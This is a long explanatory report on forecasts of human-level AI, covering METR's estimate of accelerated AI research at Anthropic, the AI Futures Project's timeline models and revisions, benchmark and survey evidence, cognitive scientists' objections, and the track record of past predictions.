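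Including unreleased models greatly changes the apparent pace of AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but the internal models rule out that reading. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration.

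Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had only limited access to internal systems and unreleased models, and that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but the analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

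In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July. Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones.

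A real speed-up seems likely, since even the skeptical analyses of the data give a ratio above 1. Its size is much less certain, and a twofold speed-up on benchmarks need not mean a twofold speed-up towards AI that can do everything a person can.

### How the AI 2027 forecasters get their dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, uses such measurements to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original model used METR's time horizon to forecast when this milestone would be reached. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group once called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

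By August 2026 the group had become less satisfied with it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, pointed out that nobody knows which time horizon would make an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will curve upwards. The three therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they trust most, uses "coding uplift", the factor $u$ by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In its simplest form, it assumes that the gain over working without AI doubles at a steady rate:

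$$u(t) - 1 = (u_0 - 1)\,2^{\,t/d}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR experiment that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put the figure at 4 in an April survey, but the forecasters suspect they overestimated it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. With that value and his other numbers unchanged, the formula gives spring 2030. If the present uplift is 2 but the gain doubles every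 three and a half months, the rate he derived from the Anthropic surveys, it gives November 2027.

The full model also tracks the growth of computing power and the number of human researchers. In the model, improvements in the AI's coding accelerate research, which in turn improves the AI. The next important milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. The milestone after that is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is at least as demanding a standard as human-level AI.

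The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. For example, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. He also lowered the chance of one by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him almost the same date. Their agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the forecasters chose the inputs to all three and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

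### How those dates have moved

The group's published forecasts have moved in both directions:

| When | Forecast | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About a 25% chance of arriving in 2027 | Superhuman coder |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 | Superhuman AI Researcher |
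| November 2026 | All the forecasters think it likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

The first row comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the next two from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the last two from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The superhuman coder, the milestone used in 2025, was slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder. The year in AI 2027's title was never its authors' shared best guess. Eli Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030 at a time when the group's model gave December 2028.

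The group also checks its scenario against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

METR's report on Anthropic led to the November revision. Lifland and colleagues combined its two main estimates, that the pace had doubled and that AI's share of the speed-up was 80%, to calculate that AI had multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8 = 1.74). This was five months ahead of the scenario, though most other measures had been behind it over the previous year. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modeling might contain errors.

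The revision depends heavily on a number that METR treated as very uncertain. The same calculation puts AI's contribution at 1.2 if the pace of progress has risen by a factor of 1.3, and at 2.4 if it has tripled. With METR's figure of 1.4 from all developers' models, the contribution is about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates the group takes seriously, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026. Someone who trusts the lower figures therefore has little reason to move the forecast from 2028 to 2027, as the group did.

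The dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, a political assumption that looks less safe than it did. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

### Results on real work

Forecasts like these assume that progress on clean tasks will carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that this mostly has not happened. Naam extrapolated METR's measure to September 2026 and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. The horizons for real tasks inside OpenAI and Google were about 12 and 9 minutes, shorter by factors of 133 and 177. He also found that the gap was widening.

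A horizon of only 12 minutes can be consistent with the same company's other results if success falls very slowly as tasks get longer. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An agent that fails on a quarter of quick tasks and about half of long ones would have a long 50% horizon but a very short 80% horizon.

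Some of those failures may have little to do with ability. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he received, and even a few would have a large effect. Suppose 15% of requests cannot succeed because a file is missing or the instructions contradict each other. The agent would then have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the curve with $b$ = 1, this cuts the 80% horizon from a quarter of the 50% horizon to a sixteenth. Employees also know their own projects, so they would finish many tasks faster than the contractors METR timed, which shortens the measured horizon further. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is also converted from ECI scores rather than measured directly.

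These points could explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of more than a hundred. The agents' results also varied by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A forecast that extrapolates a single trend line therefore depends on which type of work the line represents.

METR's own tests of models' judgment also gave mixed results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a normal part of its staff's work, and the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on test design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Work that depends on judgment is hard to reward in training because, for example, the value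 of a new research direction may take years to become clear.

But AI agents are also improving at messy work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

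The index is better evidence than METR's main tasks about whether AI can replace paid workers, because it measures finished work against a professional standard. A client would still have been better off with the human professional in most cases. But within about a year it was clear that the 2.5% had not meant real work was far beyond AI. The projects are also separate jobs with written briefs, so a high score would not show that an agent could hold a position for a year and get better at it.

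### Reliability on easy questions

A long task gives a model many chances to go wrong. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 23 steps. Halving its error rate doubles this to about 46. Small changes in reliability can therefore greatly lengthen or shorten the time horizon.

Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested reliability with *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a question counted only if the model got it right on repeated tries and in close variants, the same five averaged 86%.

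The drop from about 97% to 86% on the stricter score means that on roughly one easy question in nine, a model could get the answer but did not always do so. If the models had lacked the ability to answer 3% of the questions, they would have missed the same 3% every time, and the stricter score would also have been about 97%. An agent can catch many such errors by checking its work, which is one reason models can finish long coding tasks. Checking helps less when the model misreads what it sees. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text.

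These results suggest a delay between a model's first success at a type of work and the point when an employer can use it for that work without supervision, but they don't show that the delay will be long.

### Limits on computing power and data

Every trend has depended on rapid growth in computing power. A company that spent $1 billion on a training run and quadrupled the amount every year would be spending about $1 trillion after five years. If spending leveled off, cheaper chips and better algorithms would still bring progress, but one of its main causes would be gone. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and in the human workforce to slow down. Their timelines are still short because they expect automated research to more than make up for the slowdown.

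Data could also be a limit. In the AI Futures model, data improve in step with algorithms. Lifland thinks modeling data separately would lengthen timelines a little, at least if developers cannot fully rely on AI-generated data. The problem would be worst in areas where developers cannot check the generated data automatically, which is also where current AI models are weakest.

### Why Patel and Erdil disagree

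Dwarkesh Patel lengthened his timelines in 2025 because of doubts about AI's ability to learn on the job, but he shortened them in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

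Mathematics is in some ways a good precedent for AI research. It requires long chains of original reasoning, and many people thought AI would need much longer to do it at the highest level. Like mathematics, AI research produces results that a computer can score. However, testing an idea about how to train a large model may take weeks on thousands of expensive chips, while a mathematician can test an idea with a pencil or a proof checker.

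In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), the researcher Ege Erdil argued that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as clever researchers, so an unlimited supply of automated researchers would speed it up much less than one might expect from their number. He also expected AI to take longer to acquire skills that people find easy, such as carrying out a plan over a long period, than skills they find hard.

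Erdil gave his current estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on November 27, 2026. He gave about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway speed-up of AI research, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. If the explosion would bring full automation with it, Erdil's chance of full automation within ten years is between 20% and 50%. He therefore doubts Patel's dates but does not rule out human-level AI within a decade.

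Their disagreement is largely about whether ideas or experiments limit AI research, and the next year should provide evidence on this. If computing power is the main limit, the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic should level off as more automated researchers compete for the same chips. If the pace instead keeps climbing well past double through 2027 without a matching increase in chips, that would be hard to reconcile with a median forecast of 2040.

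## What AI researchers and cognitive scientists expect

Patel and Erdil have spent far more time on timelines than most people in AI. Surveys measure what larger groups expect, though the results depend heavily on who answers and how the organizers word the question.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the largest survey of AI researchers, was conducted in October 2023 and is the source of the 2047 date for HLMI and the 2116 date for full automation of labor. The organizers emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were about two-thirds as likely to reply as authors in general.

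Grace and colleagues did not ask for a single date. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The team fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's answers, then averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

This average reaches 50% in 2047, but it could do so even if few respondents thought the chance was near 50%. For example, the average would be the same if half of them had given HLMI by 2047 a 95% chance and the other half had given it 5%. The actual answers varied widely. Grace and colleagues note that the error band around their forecast is narrow because the sample was large, not because respondents agreed.

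Respondents to the same question had forecast 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. The 2023 forecast was 2047, a shift of 13 years in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. A survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, had already produced dates similar to those of 2023. Its median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, but the survey's definition of the term was easier to meet.

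The 2023 answers predate the reasoning models, Astra and the measured speed-up at Anthropic. No later round of the same survey seems to have appeared. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers may have become more worried because they now expect powerful AI sooner, but the two questions were different and neither was about dates.

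### How wording changed the dates

Grace and colleagues randomly split their respondents between two versions of each timing question. One half estimated the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving. The other half estimated the chance of it arriving within ten years, within twenty and by a later date. Someone with a settled forecast would give equivalent answers to both versions, but the second group's 50% date was twice as far away. The table compares these results with others from the survey.

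| What respondents estimated | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| The year when HLMI has a given chance | 17 |
| How far their own research area had come towards human level, projected forward | 19 |
| HLMI, both versions combined | 24 |
| The chance of HLMI by a given year | 34 |
| Full automation of labor, both versions combined | 93 |

The 17-year difference between answers to the two versions of the HLMI question must come almost entirely from the wording, because respondents were assigned a version at random. The difference is about as large as the gap between many people with "short" timelines and many with "long" ones. Many respondents probably worked out a forecast for the first time while answering.

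The much larger gap between HLMI and full automation is harder to explain. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. The lead-up also differed, because respondents asked about full automation first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job they thought would be among the last. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

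The gap has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys, so it isn't a fluke of one sample. The dates 2047 and 2116 are answers to nearly the same question, so quoting only 2047 is selective.

### Doubts about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 AI researchers. Seventy-six percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*).

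Voss cites the 76% figure as a reason to expect AGI later, along with Daniel Kokotajlo's move to a later date in January 2026. (Kokotajlo has since moved his forecasts earlier again.) But the researchers were judging scaling as a method and did not give a date for AGI. Someone could give scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI within ten years and, if it fails, give a new idea a 50% chance of succeeding in the same period. Their overall probability would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, so they would belong to the 76% and still expect AGI within a decade.

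The result is closer to evidence for premise 2, that current systems lack something essential, than for premise 3, that the remedy is more than ten years away. Even for premise 2, its meaning depends on what counts as a current approach. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning and on harnesses that preserve a model's reasoning. One respondent might therefore call Astra a scaled-up version of early 2025 systems, while another might say it needed the new ideas they had thought were missing.

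### The 2026 panel forecast

LEAP takes more of its members' time. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers three waves of questions from that year and puts the experts' median time at 44 minutes per survey. The 339 experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The panel also has superforecasters, who earned that label by making unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world politics.

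In Wave 8, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. AGI here means a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all desk work at no more than five times the cost. A footnote to the results describes the standard as "top human performance", which is stricter, so it is slightly unclear which standard the panelists had in mind.

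The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a vote before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median forecast year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The institute's summary gives 2050 as the experts' median date, which leaves out the 20% chance that the vote does not happen this century. Multiplying the probabilities for each date by 0.8 to include that chance gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall probability reaches one half only in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people, but it puts the typical expert's estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years somewhat below 20%.

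Panelists also seem to have expected the trend in time horizons to slow. When the survey opened, the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours on METR's tasks. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. METR estimated in January 2026 that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, the 80% horizon would complete the 2.4 doublings from 1.5 to eight hours around August 2027. Experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but anyone who expects the trend to continue has a reason to think the experts' AGI dates are too late.

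Another set of answers seems somewhat at odds with the late dates. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance of level 9 or 10, well above the roughly 20% they gave to AGI by 2039. Some may think AI could change the world as much as agriculture did without beating professionals at nearly every desk job. They also may not have checked whether their answers were consistent.

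Experts also disagree widely around the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 LEAP question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. AI solved one of these problems in 2026.

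The Forecasting Research Institute also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its published highlights omit the answers. The next two waves covered other subjects, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, so the AGI forecasts predate Astra's results and the autumn's mathematical proofs.

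### Predicting a vote

LEAP settles the AGI question by vote because no measurement could show whether a system outperforms good professionals in "every" desk occupation. Experts will judge this differently, but a vote gives a definite result that the organizers can eventually use to score the forecasts.

The drawback is that panelists are predicting other people's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks most of the panel will not acknowledge it until 2040 should answer 2040. With a standard this strict, a few occupations that are hard to automate could delay majority agreement for years.

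In an earlier question of this type, from 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match at that point. The average prediction for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported incorrectly as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics on an online forum pointed out in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The confusion is worst for a person who thinks there is a 51% chance of an unmistakable leap in AI and a 49% chance of almost no progress. Nearly everyone would vote "rapid" after the leap and nearly nobody would otherwise, so no single percentage expresses this person's belief. The institute corrected the report to say that the average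 expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The critics also disliked the choice of scenarios. Even in the "slow" one, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some homes have robots that make coffee and load the dishwasher. Panelists who expected less progress had no lower option. A co-author of the report replied that these panelists could still pick "slow" as the best match. That is true, but the label may make a fairly ambitious forecast look cautious.

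The Wave 8 question avoids the first mistake because respondents directly estimate the probability that a majority will agree. They are still forecasting the panel's verdict, which is not quite the same as forecasting AGI itself.

### Groups that expect it sooner

Other groups give much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median participant in a public forecasting survey about 2025 gave 2030 as the date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential security surveyed leaders in AI safety and related fields. About half of the 59 who agreed to share their answers put their median date for AGI between 2032 and 2037.

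| Who answered, and when | What they were predicting | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2012–13 | A machine that does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI authors, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI authors, 2023 | Machines that can do every job better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 if it happens by 2100, late 2050s overall |
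| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 if it happens by 2100 |
| Volunteers in a forecasting survey about 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AGI | Between 2032 and 2037 for about half of them |

This is partly because the volunteers' definition leaves out manual work, which HLMI includes. But their definition is at least as strict as LEAP's about mental work, and their date is still about two decades earlier.

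Selection probably explains more, because people who expect AGI soon have a stronger reason to work on AI safety, attend summits about it and fill in voluntary surveys than people who think it is a century away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that surveys of AI researchers in general may also include too many people who are optimistic about their field. Background matters as well. In all three of Grace and colleagues' surveys, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

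Company employees are an extreme case. In July 2026, 1,386 people who work at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that these companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories wanted governments to develop ways of slowing AI down, so they weren't simply advertising their employers' products. However, the signatures don't show how many of their colleagues read the statement and disagreed.

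Some groups may also forecast earlier dates because they are better informed. Employees see models months before the public does, and people who study timelines have usually followed the evidence more closely than an author who works on one narrow method. Past accuracy could help show whether a group's early dates come from better information or from attracting believers, but the results so far are mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted that year's results about as well as people who expected it later. Over a longer period, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that superforecasters and AI experts had predicted progress that was too slow, and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

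Early medians can also make forecasts look more certain than they are. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Eli Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were 2028 and 2165. Both forecasts therefore included at least a 10% chance that it would take more than a century.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

None of these surveys sampled cognitive scientists as a group. What individual cognitive scientists have written gives reasons but cannot show how many of their colleagues agree. Melanie Mitchell, whose group built the ConceptARC puzzles, has written more than most about forecasting. In her 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think", she described four mistakes behind overconfident predictions:

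1. Treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence.
2. Assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and that what is hard for people is hard for machines.
3. Describing programs in words borrowed from human thought, such as "read" or "understand", and then being misled by the words.
4. Assuming that intelligence happens entirely in the brain, so that a machine could have it without a body.

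Her warning about narrow tasks fit AlphaGo, which could only play Go. It applies less to current AI, since a single model can now write software, prove theorems and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. But it still applies to anyone who extends a trend in programming to every other kind of work.

The point about easy and hard tasks has held up better. AI produced a proof of a famous theorem in the same month that leading models were still misreading pictures people find easy. An impressive result in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about how soon AI could do an ordinary job.

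Misleading terms are still common. OpenAI calls its automated system a research "intern", although a human intern learns from one week to the next. The name ARC-AGI suggests that a system that passes the test is AGI, but the test's designers deny this.

In March 2026, Mitchell was already less definite about whether intelligence requires a body. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she was agnostic on the question, though she thought having a body makes learning more efficient. Her main doubt was about world models, the internal pictures of how things work that help people deal with novelty, partly by drawing analogies. "I don't think large language models yet have that kind of capacity," she said.

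Mitchell said this when the best models were scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra has since built what ARC Prize calls symbolic world models of the benchmark's games, the sort of ability she found missing. Whether it counts as the same ability depends on how far it extends beyond games. Her research gives a reason for caution, since models can reach correct answers through rules that fail on new cases.

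Mitchell also said that people are less general than they seem, and that much of their generality comes from living among others rather than from individual intelligence. If so, human-level AI looks a little easier, because a model would not have to be very general either, provided that it could draw on other models, tools and people as an employee does.

Asked about the divisions in AI, she said that people disagree about whether human-level intelligence needs only more scale or something new, and about how long it will take. She didn't offer a date herself. The fallacies she describes are reasons to distrust certain arguments for short timelines, but they aren't evidence that timelines are long, because a forecast can be right even when some of the arguments for it are bad.

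### Gopnik's comparison with libraries

Alison Gopnik now raises a more basic objection, that a language model is the wrong kind of thing to compare with a person. "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies", a 2025 article in *Science* that she wrote with three co-authors, puts the models in the same category as writing, print and markets. A language model condenses what many people have written, much as a price condenses what many buyers and sellers know, and neither needs a mind of its own to be useful. On this view, it makes little sense to ask when a language model will become as intelligent as a person.

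The comparison rests on the difference between passing on what people already know and discovering something new. In 2023, Gopnik and her colleagues Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy tested this with a question about tools. Someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. Most people, and most texts, associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot is the one that works. Children and adults were good at choosing objects like the teapot. The language models of the time did less well, although they were good at identifying which tools usually go together.

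The account fits a model that has only learned to predict text. It fits less well for one that also learns by trying things and seeing what happens, which is how Gopnik says children learn. Astra had to press keys to discover the rules of its games, and it could not have learned from any text what the keys did. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, also points to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic found in November while working with the company's model Claude. The proof was not in any existing text, although the ideas behind it may have been.

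Even if Gopnik is right that language models are a cultural technology, the effect on timelines depends on the definition of human-level AI. LEAP's definition concerns only the quality and price of the work, so a cultural technology could meet it without being anything like a person, just as an encyclopedia holds more facts than anyone can recall. Her argument is a much stronger reason to doubt that AI will soon meet ARC Prize's definition, which requires a system to learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

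### Other views within cognitive science

Brenden Lake and Josh Tenenbaum share Gopnik's interest in how children learn so much from so little, but they also build systems meant to do the same. Lake's 2023 work with Baroni suggests that a network can acquire a missing skill through the right kind of practice. Tenenbaum still favors explicit models of the world. In 2024 he and many colleagues published "Building machines that learn and think with people", which proposes AI "thought partners" that represent both the problem and the person they are helping. Neither work includes a forecast of human-level AI, but both treat the gap between networks and people as a well-defined engineering problem. If they are right, it is hard to be very confident that closing the gap will take several decades.

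Some of their colleagues already find language models more humanlike than expected. Keith Holyoak, who has studied human analogy since the 1980s, defended the view that GPT-4's analogies result from real reasoning. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman found that a tuned language model predicted how people learn "wudsy" better than the leading Bayesian model did. Steven Piantadosi, who designed that task, argued in 2023 that Noam Chomsky's account of language is wrong because language models learn grammar without the built-in principles it requires.

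These findings weaken premise 2, but none of them is a forecast. A model can resemble people on a ten-minute task and still be unable to do a job. The skeptics also have no result that implies a date. The only possible exception is van Rooij and colleagues' proof, which fails to show that human behavior is unlearnable.

### Williams on the limits of skepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams considers how much a skeptic can justifiably conclude. He questions a set of views he calls the "superintelligence perspective". It holds that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that systems far more capable than any person will quickly follow, and that these systems will transform the world soon afterwards.

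Williams doubts this, and describes his position as "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible skeptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and does not assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never copy. By this standard, someone who still calls language models fancy auto-complete does not qualify. Williams counts the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who developed the account of the English past tense with Marcus, among the responsible skeptics.

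One of his general reasons for doubt is that predictions of enormous, sudden change are usually wrong, so they need unusually strong evidence. This is a sensible starting point, but evidence can shift it considerably. Suppose a skeptic gives the perspective a 1% chance, then sees results that are ten times as likely if it is true as if it is false. The skeptic should now give it about a 9% chance. The perspective would still probably be wrong, but a 9% chance of such a large change would matter a great deal to governments.

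Williams draws a similar conclusion. He knows of no decisive argument against the perspective, so skeptics have to accept that it may be right. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also argues that the best skeptical arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. They are reasons to expect that AI will improve its successors more slowly, that its abilities will be more uneven and that society will take longer to change.

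His distinction applies to much of what cognitive scientists have said. Mitchell's point that AI lacks world models and Gopnik's that it lacks curiosity are reasons to expect delay, but neither includes an estimate of how long. The claim Williams doubts, that superintelligence will arrive in the next few years, is also much stronger than a forecast of human-level AI within ten years. Someone could share all his doubts and still give human-level AI an even chance by 2036.

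## How accurate earlier forecasts have been

AI researchers have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s. The early forecasts failed, which fits Williams's point that predictions of enormous change are usually wrong. In recent years, though, many experts have made the opposite mistake and expected too little progress.

### The first forecasts

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. He and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

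Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Writers usually date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016) traced it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest relative advantage, such as working in rough surroundings and serving others face to face. Muehlhauser therefore thinks it unclear whether Simon meant anything like human-level AI. Even so, the claim that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980 was badly wrong.

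The best-known forecast by Marvin Minsky, another founder, may not be his. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in Life magazine, quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied having said this. The article is unreliable in other ways. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes the robot Shakey as ready to spend months exploring the moon when, according to a later history, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

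In 1967 Minsky wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date 16 years later, expecting a machine far more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years.

The rest of the field was more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. Even so, more than half wrongly expected it by 2022.

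Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. Failed forecasts of human-level AI therefore had one main period, from 1956 to 1973, rather than forming the unbroken series that people sometimes describe.

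In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the AI methods of the day, and Muehlhauser judges him largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. His case shows that an objection to current methods can be good evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. But he was criticizing AI built from explicit symbols and rules, which is part of what Marcus wants to bring back, so Dreyfus's success doesn't favor today's objection in particular.

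### What the failed forecasts had in common

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. They found some support for the joke that it is always about twenty years away. The predicted date was 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

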